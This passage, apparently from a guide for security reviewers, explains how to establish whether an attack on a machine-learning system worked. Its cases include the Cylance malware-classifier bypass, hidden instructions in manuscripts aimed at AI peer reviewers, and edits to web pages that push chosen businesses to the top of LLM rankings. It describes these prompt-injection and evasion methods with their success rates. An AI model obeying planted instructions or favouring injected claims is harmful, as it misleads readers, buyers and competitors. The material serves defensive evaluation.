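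Skylight Cyber first turned on the product's detailed logs, which showed each file's score. The researchers then found the scoring function inside the program and called it directly, so they could test any file on their own computer. Most features looked hard to change without breaking the malware, but strings, the pieces of readable text inside a file, were easier. The program looked up each string in a large table and adjusted the features whenever it found a match.

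The table contained only hashes of strings, so the researchers had to guess where to find suitable text. Cylance kept a short list of exceptions for particular families of programs, and one entry was named after an online game. The researchers suspected that Cylance had also trained its main model to favor that game. They bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of text and added all of it to Mimikatz. Later they kept only the strings whose hashes appeared in the model's table, and the bypass still worked.

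MITRE and Skylight Cyber disagree about what let the malware through. In MITRE's account, it was the exception list, a second model that overrode the first. Skylight Cyber says it considered imitating a file on the list but gave up because it would have had to match thousands of features. It used the list only as a clue to what the main model favored. The test with selected strings fits Skylight Cyber's account better, though why the model favored the game is still a guess. An engineer who relied on MITRE's record might delete the exception for the game and leave the string features unchanged.

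Skylight Cyber reports that the attack worked on all of the top ten malware for May 2019. The other published success rates range from 50% to almost 90%. In its larger test, Skylight Cyber first added the strings once to each of the 384 files, then found that adding them several times improved the scores further. The 88.54% figure (340 files) comes from the version with repeated additions. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* rounds it to "almost 90 percent". SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports over 83% for a test of the same size, and Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, gives 84%. Both lower figures would fit 321 or 322 files and probably describe the version with a single addition, but this is an inference because neither article identifies the test.

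The 50% figure comes from Cylance's internal test. CERT Coordination Center's official note VU#489481, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), lists it next to a figure of about 85% for the researchers' test. The note does not describe Cylance's test, so the company may have used different files or strings, or a stricter definition of success. The center concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

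Cylance accepted that there was a flaw but denied that it was a "universal bypass". In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the company called it a way around one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". This objection concerns the action taken, the weakest of the technical steps. Skylight Cyber ran altered hacking tools on virtual machines with Cylance installed, and nothing stopped them. For the 384 files, however, it showed only that scores and labels changed, and another component might have blocked some of those files when they ran. "Universal" is also too strong for an attack that left 44 of the 384 files detected.

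Skylight Cyber published on 18 July 2019 without giving Cylance time to prepare a patch. Within three days, Cylance announced three changes:

- The parser, which reads a file before the model scores it, would detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
- The model would detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight.
- Cylance removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

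Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had "fully remediated" the flaw, and the center's note dates the patch to 21 July. But Cylance's statement that day covered only scoring in the cloud and promised the update for customers' computers within the next few days. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not verify this. A reviewer would therefore record a separate result for each edition.

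The center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find, but judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". In its note, the center said it had inferred this from neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such deception harder.

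### Malware and spam detectors since 2019

Both cases are now historical, and neither shows how a current product would respond. Later work shows that the general weakness outlasted these models. In a 2021 exercise in MITRE's catalogue, researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked the company's own detector. The product extracted features from files on the user's computer and sent them to a model in the cloud, so the researchers could study the features but, unlike Skylight Cyber, could not open the model. Most of the malware they altered to fool a surrogate model also evaded the real product.

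*Defending NLP Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a Harvey Mudd College student project for Proofpoint, reports that the company's email classifiers often received messages altered to trick them but still readable to people. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a high-volume phishing campaign that put invisible characters inside financial words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognize them. This was a criminal attack rather than an exercise, but its volume alone does not show how many messages got through.

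Some vendors now train their detectors on altered malware they generate themselves. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* claims that this significantly improves detection of malware altered to evade detectors. CrowdStrike is assessing its own product, so a reviewer would still have to test the version in use.

### Hidden instructions for AI reviewers

Some scientists who review papers for journals and conferences ask a language model to assess the manuscript. The model receives the request and the manuscript together as text, and may follow instructions that the paper's authors have planted. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this indirect prompt injection. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) explains that instructions in white text are hidden from human readers but can still pass through text extraction into review tools.

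In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper that contained such instructions. The authors admitted inserting them, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026), which summarizes the original reporting.

| Step | What the sources report | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Access and knowledge | Authors submit their own files and need not know which model a reviewer uses | Observed |
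| Signal changed | White text in one-point type in the data-availability statement of a revised manuscript | Observed; the authors confirmed it |
| Feature affected | A reviewer's language model reads the hidden text | Assumed |
| Score moved | The model writes a more favorable review | Assumed |
| Threshold crossed | The editor decides to accept because of that review | Assumed |
| Action taken | The journal published the paper | Observed |
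| Party affected | The journal's readers and competing authors | Assumed |
| Budget | One manuscript and a few lines of text | Inferred |

The beginning and end of this path are certain, but no evidence connects them. The journal might have published the paper without the hidden text. The least supported step is the hidden text reaching a model, since the reports do not establish that any reviewer of this paper used one. The authors added the hidden text in a revision, so it cannot have affected reviews of the original submission.

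The retraction did not depend on these missing steps. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher found a breach of its editorial policies, and planting the instructions was enough for that. The 2026 policy of the machine-learning conference ICLR also classes hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. In security terms, planting the instructions was an incident whether or not it exposed a vulnerability.

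There is separate evidence that some reviewers pass papers to language models. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists a July report about a conference that caught AI reviews with hidden prompts. If an organizer plants a harmless instruction and a review follows it, the organizer has observed the step missing from the retracted paper's case.

Even when a reviewer uses a model, the hidden text may never reach it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes an experiment that placed hidden text at the end of papers' conclusions. One review system could process only a limited length and usually cut off the conclusion, so the experimenters added the text directly to the model's input. This tests how the model responds to the text, but it bypasses the length limit that a real author would face.

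Evidence that hidden instructions change AI reviews is mixed. Tomorrow's Publisher summarizes an experiment in *JAMA Network Open* in which hidden instructions raised the scores that three AI systems gave in simulated medical reviews. In some conditions, recommendations to accept went from none to nearly all. But when *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested an instruction from a real preprint, the model ignored the request to leave out negative points. It reviewed the paper positively both with and without the hidden text, so the test showed no effect.

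Investigators can also lose the evidence of the signal. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another preprint, in which the researcher Nick Brown found an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same color as the graph. The instruction was not in the journal version. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), a study of 18 such manuscripts, warns that authors can add instructions for the review period and remove them before publication. A journal that wants to investigate later therefore has to keep the exact file its reviewers received.

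Authors can also influence AI reviews without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports an attack that only rephrases a paper's abstract, leaving the science unchanged. It requires no knowledge of the reviewing model, takes about five minutes and costs about $1 for a ten-page paper. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original AI review had suggested rejection. On a 10-point scale, it raised ratings by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

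For rephrased abstracts, the rise in the score is therefore observed, at least in experiments. The effect on editors is still an assumption, since Gal says only that inflated reviews could sway them. The signal is also harder to establish than in the retracted paper, because an abstract rewritten to raise a model's score looks much like one that has had ordinary editing. Without drafts or an admission, an investigator could rarely mark that step as more than inferred.

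## How do reviewers show that the attack moved the score, and not chance or ordinary error?

Suppose seller D adds the word "cashmere" to the title of a plain wool blanket. A reviewer then runs 200 searches for blankets and throws and finds the listing in the top ten for 64 of them. That number alone is no evidence of an attack, because the listing might have reached the top ten 60 times under its old title. The reviewer needs a control run with the old title and everything else unchanged, so that only the new word can explain the difference.

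### Setting up the comparison

In a paired test, the reviewer runs each query once with the original title and once with the edited one, and keeps the price, photographs, competing listings and model the same. D has many rivals for "blanket" and few for "grey wool blanket 150 x 200", and pairing stops such differences between queries from hiding the effect of the edit. Ordinary errors also tend to cancel out, because a model that ranks D too high for a query usually does so under both titles.

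The reviewer should also try a harmless change of about the same size, because a model may respond to any edit, for instance by favoring longer titles. If D's blanket is washable, the reviewer can add "washable", which has as many letters as "cashmere". If both words raise the listing equally, the false claim about the material did not cause the rise.

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) used this kind of control to study brand bias in *The Popular Get More Popular*. They gave four language models a shopping question and five product pages to rank, then changed one page. Some versions changed the page's style but kept every fact and stayed within 15% of the original length. These rewrites gained 0.02 places on average (95% interval −0.001 to 0.049). The same page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand and product names than under invented ones. Rewording had almost no effect, so the models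 were not simply reacting to any change in the text.

Language models can also answer the same request differently each time, and the order of the products in the request can affect the ranking. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a study of AI shopping agents, deals with both problems before testing any change to a seller's description. It describes 200 baseline trials per product category, in which eight products appear in random positions and nothing else changes. OWASP likewise recommends running a test several times, with the model version, prompts, permissions and configuration used in production. Repeated runs of one query still test only that query, so the reviewer should combine their results, for example by taking the median position, before comparing the two titles.

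Personalisation can produce a false difference when the two runs use different accounts. Monaco and colleagues asked AI search engines for product recommendations, with and without three sentences describing an imaginary buyer. In three of the four product sectors, 25–46% of the answers without a description involved a web search containing a price word, compared with 86–96% with two of the descriptions. On eBay, the title of the last item clicked affects the ranking, so one click on D's listing could change the next search. The reviewer should therefore use fresh sessions, or accounts with identical histories, and read the results without clicking. Results from fresh sessions apply to new visitors, so the reviewer may want to repeat the test with a few typical buying histories.

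The marketplace retrains its model every Sunday night, so the reviewer should test both titles between Monday and Saturday. Alternating the titles makes it likely that a rival's price cut will affect both. If the attack works through training data, the operator instead has to compare a model retrained with the suspect data to one retrained without it.

Test accounts can also interfere with one another. Suppose twelve accounts click on D's listing while twelve others serve as controls. The clicks enter the logs for the whole site, so after retraining, D also ranks higher for the control accounts. The reviewer would find no difference between the groups even though the attack worked. Using a rival listing as the control overstates the effect instead. If D rises from fourth to third and pushes C down to fourth, the gap between them changes by two places although D gained only one.

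Edits to several listings in the same search can also interfere with one another. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how much rewriting a document improves its position among a language model's citations, and found that the gain shrank as more documents in the same list were rewritten the same way. A reviewer who edits ten blanket listings at once may therefore underestimate what one seller could achieve alone.

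### Two hundred searches

With the original title, D's listing reaches the top ten for 18 of the 200 queries. With "cashmere" added, it reaches the top ten for 64. The paired results are:

| | Top ten with "cashmere" | Outside with "cashmere" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten with original title | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Outside with original title | 50 | 132 | 182 |
| Total | 64 | 136 | 200 |

The edit gained 50 queries and lost 4, so the difference is

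(50 − 4) / 200 = 0.23, or 23 percentage points.

To calculate the interval, give each gained query a value of 1, each lost query −1 and every other query 0. The mean is 0.23. The mean of the squared values is 54/200 = 0.27, because gains and losses both square to 1. The variance is therefore 0.27 − 0.23² = 0.2171, and the standard error, which measures how much the mean would vary between samples of queries, is

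√(0.2171 / 200) = 0.033.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 16.5 to 29.5 percentage points. If the reviewer repeated the test with many new samples of queries, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

McNemar's test asks whether the changes go in one direction more often than chance would explain. If the edit were useless, a query that changed would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The 146 queries that did not change drop out. In the version that Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, call asymptotic, the test statistic is

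z = (50 − 4) / √(50 + 4) = 6.26.

A useless edit would produce a value this far from zero, in either direction, about 4 times in 10 billion.

With fewer changes, the result can depend on the version of the test. Fagerland and colleagues discuss a medical study of 21 children in which seven changed in one direction and one in the other. The asymptotic test gives a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) of 0.034. The exact test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly, gives 0.070. Of these two results, only the first is significant at the usual 5% level. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which gives 0.039, because the exact test is too conservative and misses real effects. A reviewer who expects few changes should choose the version before seeing the results.

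A report that gives only the totals, 18 and 64, leaves out the gains and losses needed for the interval. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, explain how to recover them if the report also gives the p-value. A reader could work back from the p-value to z = 6.26 and calculate (64 − 18)² / 6.26² ≈ 54 changed queries. Reviewers can spare readers this work by printing all four counts.

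These calculations treat the queries as independent, although "wool blanket" and "woollen blanket" may return almost the same listings. If the 200 queries are 40 searches, each worded five ways, the true interval is probably wider. Monaco and colleagues faced this problem with 38,400 rankings based on 24 questions. They calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing 24 questions at random, allowing repeats, and including all the rankings for each question drawn. The reviewer can do the same with groups of similar queries.

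A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not identify the cause. Suppose adding "washable" to the title puts the listing in the top ten for 21 queries, gaining 6 and losing 3 compared with the original title. The difference is 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.4. Lengthening the title can then explain only a small part of the 23 points.

### The best of a hundred titles

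The calculation also assumes that the reviewer chose "cashmere" before looking at the results. Suppose instead that the reviewer tried 100 titles, all useless, and reported the best one. If each title independently has a 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994, or more than 99%.

On average, five of the 100 titles would appear to work by chance. Titles compared with the same control run are not fully independent, so the exact probability will differ, but the reviewer can still easily mistake a chance result for an attack.

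Reviewers can correct for this by retesting the chosen title, unchanged, on queries that weren't used to choose it. A useless title then has only a 5% chance of passing. The retest also gives a fairer estimate of the size of the effect. Even if several titles work, the best result is probably partly due to chance, so the first measurement of the chosen title tends to be too high.

Another option is to demand stronger evidence from each title. Dividing the 5% level by 100 gives a p-value limit of 0.0005, which the "cashmere" result would easily meet even if it were the best of 100 titles. The estimate of 23 points could still be too high. Either way, the report should state how many titles the reviewer tried, including the abandoned ones.

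Reviewers who use a language model to measure the outcome have more ways to make this error. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) considers a researcher who wants an ineffective diet program to look successful. Participants list what they ate on a day before the program and a day after it, and a language model judges which day had fewer calories. The researcher looks for settings that make the model choose the later day more often. The paper proposes fixing the study's plan in advance, or preregistering it, for a model that does not exist yet. Reviewers can easily do the same here because the marketplace retrains its model every week. They can send the operator the title, queries and definition of success on Friday, then compare both titles on the new model on Monday.

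### Inserting text into pages that a language model ranks

Some AI assistants answer a request for the best restaurants in a city by searching the web, reading several pages and writing a ranked list. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested whether someone who controls one of those pages can put a chosen business first. For each of four travel and restaurant requests, they saved the pages, edited one that mentioned the business, and gave the whole set to the model again in the same order. They used two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, giving eight combinations of request and model.

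Sonnet 5 also wrote the edits for both ranking models. In each trial it used one of 23 techniques and made up to 20 attempts, seeing where the business ranked after each one. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. As a control, the researchers submitted the unedited pages 20 times for each combination, to match the attacker's limit. The business never came first in these 160 answers. In one combination, the model gave 16 different answers to identical input, but the business's rank did not change.

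Some of the 62 successes may have been luck, because each search stopped as soon as the business came first. The researchers therefore ran each winning edit ten more times in fresh sessions. The business came first in 80.5% of these runs, though two edits never worked again. Since only half the trials had produced a winning edit, an attacker who searched once and then used the result would have had about a 40% chance of first place in a later answer. The winning edits worked again much more often on Haiku (94%) than on Sonnet (58%).

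Caville and colleagues also took eight techniques that had worked well on two of the requests and tried them on the other two, where the techniques succeeded in 22 of 32 trials. This shows that the techniques work on new requests. It doesn't show that one fixed text does, because the attacking model wrote new edits each time.

False claims presented as ordinary page content worked better than commands to the model. In visible text, claims and ready-made rankings put the target in first place in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for commands. In one trial, the attacker edited a tour company's own website, hiding an invented top ranking and review figures in the titles of links. The company, which had not been on the list, reached first place on the ninth attempt. Comparing claims with commands partly controls for the effect of adding text, since both add it in the same place. But the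 experiment did not test neutral text of similar length.

Whether an edit worked on the other model depended on which model it was developed on. For a request about vegan pizza, edits developed on Haiku put the restaurant first every time on Haiku but only 17.5% of the time on Sonnet. Edits developed on Sonnet put it first 83% of the time on Sonnet and every time on Haiku. A reviewer who tested only the Haiku edits on Sonnet would have badly underestimated how vulnerable Sonnet was. Caville and colleagues caution that the results describe eight combinations, not AI recommendations in general.

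Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, ran a broader comparison of 15 ways of editing a description, using 729 products and other items grouped into 83 lists. A language model ranked each list with the original and the edited description, using the same ten random orders for both, and the researchers took the item's median position for each version. They divided the places gained by the largest possible gain, so moving from last to first scores 1.

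The strongest method tested texts on the ranking model and refined the most successful ones. It raised items by 0.18 on average, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24% of items into first place. In total, 32% of items finished first, but some of those had been first before the edit.

Its lead over the next method was 0.054, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.096. The lead was no longer statistically significant after Nimase and colleagues corrected for the 276 pairs of methods and variants they compared, although the interval alone would suggest a real difference.

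Mostly the same methods worked best on all four language models, but the size of their gains varied. One rewriting method gained 0.08 on GPT-4o-mini and 0.28 on Mistral-7B. All four models are small or old by current standards, so neither number reliably predicts the method's gain on a current assistant.

The test set-up mattered even more. Nimase and colleagues scored texts from an earlier attack with that attack's own evaluation program and found an average gain of 0.25. The same texts on the same model gained 0.05 under the shared procedure. The procedures differed in the wording of the request, the layout of the list and the number of item orders tested, and the researchers did not establish which difference was responsible. A finding therefore needs to include the exact prompt and item order as well as the inserted text.

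These experiments also show that choosing a harmless rewrite can be hard. Rewriting a description to sound more authoritative gained 0.08 in *GEO-Bench* but almost nothing in Monaco and colleagues' experiment. Puerto and colleagues tested more than 1,900 queries and found most such rewriting methods largely ineffective. The first two results may differ because Monaco and colleagues discarded any rewrite that added or removed a fact, while edited texts in *GEO-Bench* included claims such as "the ultimate choice". The lists and models also differed. A reviewer should check a supposedly harmless rewrite for new claims before using it as a control.

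### Offline copy, surrogate or live system

Caville and colleagues edited only saved copies of web pages, and Nimase and colleagues never tested a deployed search engine. This protected real users, but it also meant the edited text always reached the model. A live search engine first has to find the page, and the edit may make that less likely.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested whether attacks on product recommendations still work when a search engine must first find the product. They used Amazon product data and 200 queries for each of two search methods. When they placed the attacked product directly among those a language model considered, an attack that added a fixed command to the description got the product into the top three recommendations for 41–46% of queries. They then returned the edited product to the catalogue and ran the whole process,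 in which a search engine finds candidates, a model reorders them and the language model recommends three. The success rate fell to 12–17.5%, largely because the added text made the product harder to find. Across seven attacks, the search missed about a fifth of the edited products.

Skipping the search can also make an attack look weaker than it is. An attack that repeated the buyer's query in the product description did slightly better in the full process, rising from 44.5% to 48% with one search method and from 54.5% to 59% with the other. Even this test left out personalisation, moderation, customer ratings and sales history.

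Reviewers can best measure the size of an effect on an offline copy of the operator's system, where they can keep the model fixed and run thousands of pairs without affecting buyers. The result applies to the saved model and the stages included in the copy. OWASP advises testers to send a test document through the real process for adding documents, and to confirm that the search finds it before checking how the model responds.

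A surrogate can help develop an attack, but success on it does not prove success on the target, as Proof Pudding's surrogate of the Proofpoint filter showed. *E-GEO* (2025) is further removed from the target because it replaces live shopping engines with five general language models given a ranking prompt. The paper calls this a "simplified but faithful stand-in", but the models are not copies built from any one engine's answers. Because gains varied so much between models in *GEO-Bench*, the reviewer should use a surrogate to choose a promising edit and then measure its effect on the target with fresh queries.

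Only a live test shows that the attack gets past every filter and competitor on the real site. But the reviewer cannot keep the rest of the marketplace from changing during the test, and an outsider sees positions rather than scores. Operators can reduce these problems by randomly assigning visitors to different versions. *PageLLM* (2025) describes such a test of a new ranking system on a shopping site. It used half the site's traffic for more than a week, reached over 10 million people and detected a 0.14% rise in the click rate. A test that large may be acceptable for a ranking meant to help buyers, but not for an attack meant to mislead them.

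Even a small live attack can hurt people. A buyer might pay for cashmere and receive wool. False reports could reduce seller C's sales or lead moderators to suspend the listing. The harm can also outlast the test. The marketplace trains on fourteen days of logs, so two Sunday retrainings would use the false reports unless someone removed them.

An outside reviewer also needs permission, because the marketplace's terms forbid opening several accounts. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel warn that bans on "automatic data collection" can deter outside researchers. They recommend that AI companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules.

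With permission, the reviewer can create two listings, one standing in for seller D's and the other for seller C's, and choose searches that few buyers make. The reviewer should agree on a limit on clicks and reports beforehand, and give the operator a log of them so that engineers can remove them before Sunday. Rare searches may not behave like "wool blanket", so the reviewer should use the live test to check whether the attack gets through the real system, and the offline copy to estimate the size of its effect.

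## How is the consequence measured when no data are stolen and no machine is taken over?

Adding "cashmere" to the title of seller D's listing increased the number of searches in which it ranked in the top ten from 18 to 64 out of 200. The operator doesn't know how many buyers saw the listing, or whether any of them paid for cashmere and received wool. The consequence of such an attack has four levels, and each needs its own evidence.

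| Level | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The model predicts more purchases for D's listing | Scores from the operator's logs, with a control run |
| Rank or threshold | The listing passes a competitor or reaches 0.30 | Positions for a fixed set of searches, or the score and the threshold setting |
| Decision or exposure | The site puts the listing on the home page, or more buyers see it | A record of the action, and counts of views or an estimate from positions |
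| Harm | Buyers overpay for wool, and competitors lose sales | Orders, refunds and competitors' sales, compared with an estimate of the same week without the attack |

An attack's effect can stop at any level. D's score could rise from 0.24 to 0.27, but D would stay fourth because C has 0.28. D could climb from 45th to 35th in a list that buyers rarely scroll through. Or buyers may see the listing, notice that the photographs show ordinary wool, and choose another blanket. The harmed party may also be an institution, as when Romania's constitutional court annulled the 2024 presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok.

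Published work sometimes rates harm without measuring the effects that lead to it. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) compares how far several attacks moved items in the recommendations and concludes, "The greater the rank shift, the more harmful the attack." But an item can move from 20,000th to 10,000th place and still reach nobody. In *FRAME*, a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) instead ask the system's owner to rate how severe an incorrect output would be, from 0 to 1. The answer may help with a severity rating or with deciding what to test first, but it is a judgement about possible harm, made before anyone has attacked the system.

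### Scores and positions

Studies of recommender systems commonly report one of two measures (*Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, 2023). Prediction shift is the change in the model's predicted rating for the attacked item, usually averaged over users. The hit ratio at k (HR@k) is the share of ordinary users whose top k recommendations include the item. For a search engine, the reviewer can count searches instead of users. By that count, D's HR@10 rose from 9% to 32%.

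Suppose a film enters a user's top ten when its predicted rating reaches 4.5 stars. An attack that raises the prediction from 2.0 to 3.5 stars for every user has a prediction shift of 1.5, but its hit ratio is zero because the film enters nobody's top ten. Another attack raises it from 4.4 to 4.6, a shift of only 0.2, and puts the film in every user's top ten. *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019) uses a form of hit ratio for this reason, noting that a strong prediction shift does not necessarily mean an effective attack.

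The hit ratio also has a weakness, because HR@10 does not change when a listing climbs from tenth place to first or from 40th to 11th.

### From twelfth place to third

Exposure is the share of users' attention that an item's position is expected to give it. A common estimate, relative to the attention that the top item receives, is

exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

First place has an exposure of 1, and third place has 1/log₂ 4 = 0.50. Suppose a search for "throw" returns 40 listings, and an attack moves D's listing from twelfth place to third. D's exposure rises from 1/log₂ 13 = 0.27 to 0.50, a gain of 0.23.

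Each of the nine listings that D passes drops one place. The former third listing loses 0.069, the fourth loses 0.044, and the losses shrink to 0.009 for the eleventh. Together they lose exactly what D gained, because the intermediate terms cancel:

(e₃ − e₄) + (e₄ − e₅) + … + (e₁₁ − e₁₂) = e₃ − e₁₂ = 0.23

Here e₃ is the exposure of third place, and so on. The former third listing loses 14% of its exposure, which is 30% of the total loss, while the eleventh loses 3% of its own. A reviewer looking for harmed sellers should therefore start near the top of the list.

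Gains and losses balance exactly because the formula assigns a fixed amount of attention to the whole list. Real buyers who see an irrelevant blanket in third place may scroll further than usual or leave the site. The formula also does not account for the listings themselves, although a buyer who finds the right blanket in first place may never look at the third. It uses the same smooth curve for every screen, but a phone may show two listings at a time, and the eleventh listing may lose most of its viewers if a page break follows the tenth.

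The curve also falls too slowly for long lists. It gives 20,000th place an exposure of 0.07, about a quarter of the value for twelfth place, even though nobody would see an item ranked that low. Researchers often avoid this by counting exposure only within the top 10 or 20. An operator can do better by measuring how often buyers view each position. It should shuffle the order for a small share of searches during the measurement, because the top listings may otherwise attract attention for their quality rather than their position.

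### Ten fake accounts

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how few accounts an attacker needs to promote an item by poisoning a recommender system. The attacker promotes an unsuitable book indirectly, using fake accounts that interact with both it and another book that the model can more easily recommend to the intended readers. The model learns to associate the two books and begins recommending the unsuitable one. The attacker designs the accounts' histories using a surrogate model trained on part of the data.

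Mao and colleagues added ten fake accounts to a dataset of Amazon book ratings with 21,965 users and 20,679 books. They measured HR@20, the share of users whose top 20 recommendations included the target book. Among users with similar tastes, HR@20 rose from zero to 1.14%. Among randomly chosen users, it reached 0.40%. An earlier attack with the same number of fake accounts left it at zero in both groups.

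The size of the effect depends on how long a list the reviewer examines. With five fake accounts and a different recommendation model, the results for randomly chosen users were:

| Length of list | Hit ratio without attack | Hit ratio with attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006% | 0.13% |
| 20 | 0.008% | 0.33% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.61% |

The hit ratio rose about 42-fold for a list of 20 and less than fivefold for a list of 50, although the rise in percentage points was larger for the longer list. The reviewer should choose the list length that users see on the real site and report the hit ratio before and after the attack, not only the increase.

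An average position can hide the effect. In one version of the experiment, the promoted book reached the top 20 for 0.36% of the intended users, but its average position was 20,338th out of 20,679 because it stayed near the bottom for almost everyone else. Mao and colleagues also report exposure within the top 20, which averaged 0.0955% of the maximum. Dividing this by the 0.36% hit ratio gives about 0.26 per hit, roughly the exposure of thirteenth place, so even the users who received the recommendation usually had to look some way down the list to find it.

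The weakest result comes from a smaller set of film ratings, where the comparison does not show that one fake account is enough to raise the hit ratio. The ratio was 6.20% with the account and 5.82% without it, a difference of 0.38 percentage points. The published results include a second measurement without an attack, on the same data and type of model, and it was 5.36%. The two measurements without an attack therefore differ by 0.46 points, more than the difference attributed to the fake account.

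All these results cover only recommendations in an offline copy. Mao and colleagues did not test whether the accounts would get past a real platform's bot checks, and the experiment involved no book purchases.

### Beside 200 videos

*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) describes attacks on live websites. At the time, YouTube relied heavily on co-visitation, recommending videos that people had often watched in the same session. The researchers wrote a program that repeatedly opened a target video together with other videos they had chosen, so that YouTube would suggest the target beside those videos.

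Their preferred measure of exposure was the probability that a random visit to the site shows the target. This is the sum of the shares of all visits that go to pages listing the target. Being listed beside 100 videos that each receive 0.0001% of visits adds only 0.01%, while being listed beside one video that receives 1% of visits adds a hundred times as much. Counting only the number of lists would rank the first case higher.

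Yang and colleagues could not calculate this probability for YouTube because they did not know the view counts of all its videos. Instead, they reported that after three weeks, each of 20 promoted videos appeared beside more than 200 others on average, which together had more than 600,000 views. The attack needed only one computer and a service that disguised its address, for about $10 a month.

The 600,000 past views indicate how popular the surrounding videos were, not how many people saw the target, and future viewers might still ignore the suggestion. Yang and colleagues did not report whether more people watched the promoted videos. The attack also worked on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, but on a smaller scale; on Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared beside just over 20 others. These results are historical. Google had already described a newer recommender based on deep learning, and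 Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would affect it.

### A loan just over the line

When a system acts on whether a score crosses a threshold, the score's original distance from the threshold can matter more than how much an attack changes it. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose predicted probability of default is 0.20 or higher. An applicant who overstates their income and lowers the prediction from 0.60 to 0.35 is still refused. Another who lowers it from 0.21 to 0.19 receives the loan. Small changes far below the threshold can also matter if the lender uses the score to set the interest rate.

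The false-negative rate at the operating threshold measures this consequence directly. For a lender, it is the share of future defaulters whom the model accepts. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much false application data could raise this rate, using about 396,000 past loans from Lending Club, a US company that connected borrowers with investors. The attacks could change only an applicant's income, debt-to-income ratio, credit balance, share of the credit limit in use, loan purpose and postcode.

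The results below are for logistic regression, a simple and widely used scoring model, on test sets of about 62,600 loans. Ranking quality is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen defaulted one.

| Change to the application | False-negative rate | Loans accepted | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 45,146 | 0.904 |
| Shifts of limited size in the applicant's favor | 35.0% | 46,481 | 0.862 |
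| The smallest shift that crosses the threshold | 43.8% | 47,557 | 0.870 |
| Random extreme values | 26.3% | 43,782 | 0.861 |

The smallest shift that crosses the threshold caused the most wrong decisions, with 2,411 more loans accepted than without an attack. But it damaged ranking quality the least of the three attacks, because it moves a defaulter just past the threshold, and most reliable borrowers still score higher. A reviewer who compared only ranking quality would have called random values the worst attack, although they made the model accept fewer people. Random values are also a rough control, because they show that corrupting these fields does not in itself help applicants.

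The 43.8% figure is for a case in which every future defaulter manipulates the application and has full knowledge of the model. Some of the permitted changes are also generous. In the size-limited attacks, each numerical field could move by up to a tenth of its range, which would be $25,000 if incomes ran from zero to $250,000. Lenders usually get credit balances from a credit bureau, so an applicant would have to pay off debt to lower them, which might make the applicant a better risk. Niewzwaag and colleagues call their attacks "stylised approximations" and say that the attacks do not fully represent lenders' checks. Lending Club had granted all the loans in the data, so the refusals and acceptances are simulated.

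Other work sets narrower limits on which fields an attacker can change. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists self-reported income and repayment amounts among the fields that attackers can often change, and date of birth and account age among those they cannot. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested how much such limits matter. They also required the values in each altered record to be consistent, so that a loan's monthly instalment, for instance, matched its amount, interest rate and term.

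| Rules for the attack | Valid changed predictions, loan data | Valid changed predictions, online payments |
|---|---|---|
| No limits, invalid records discarded afterwards | 3.7 | 0 |
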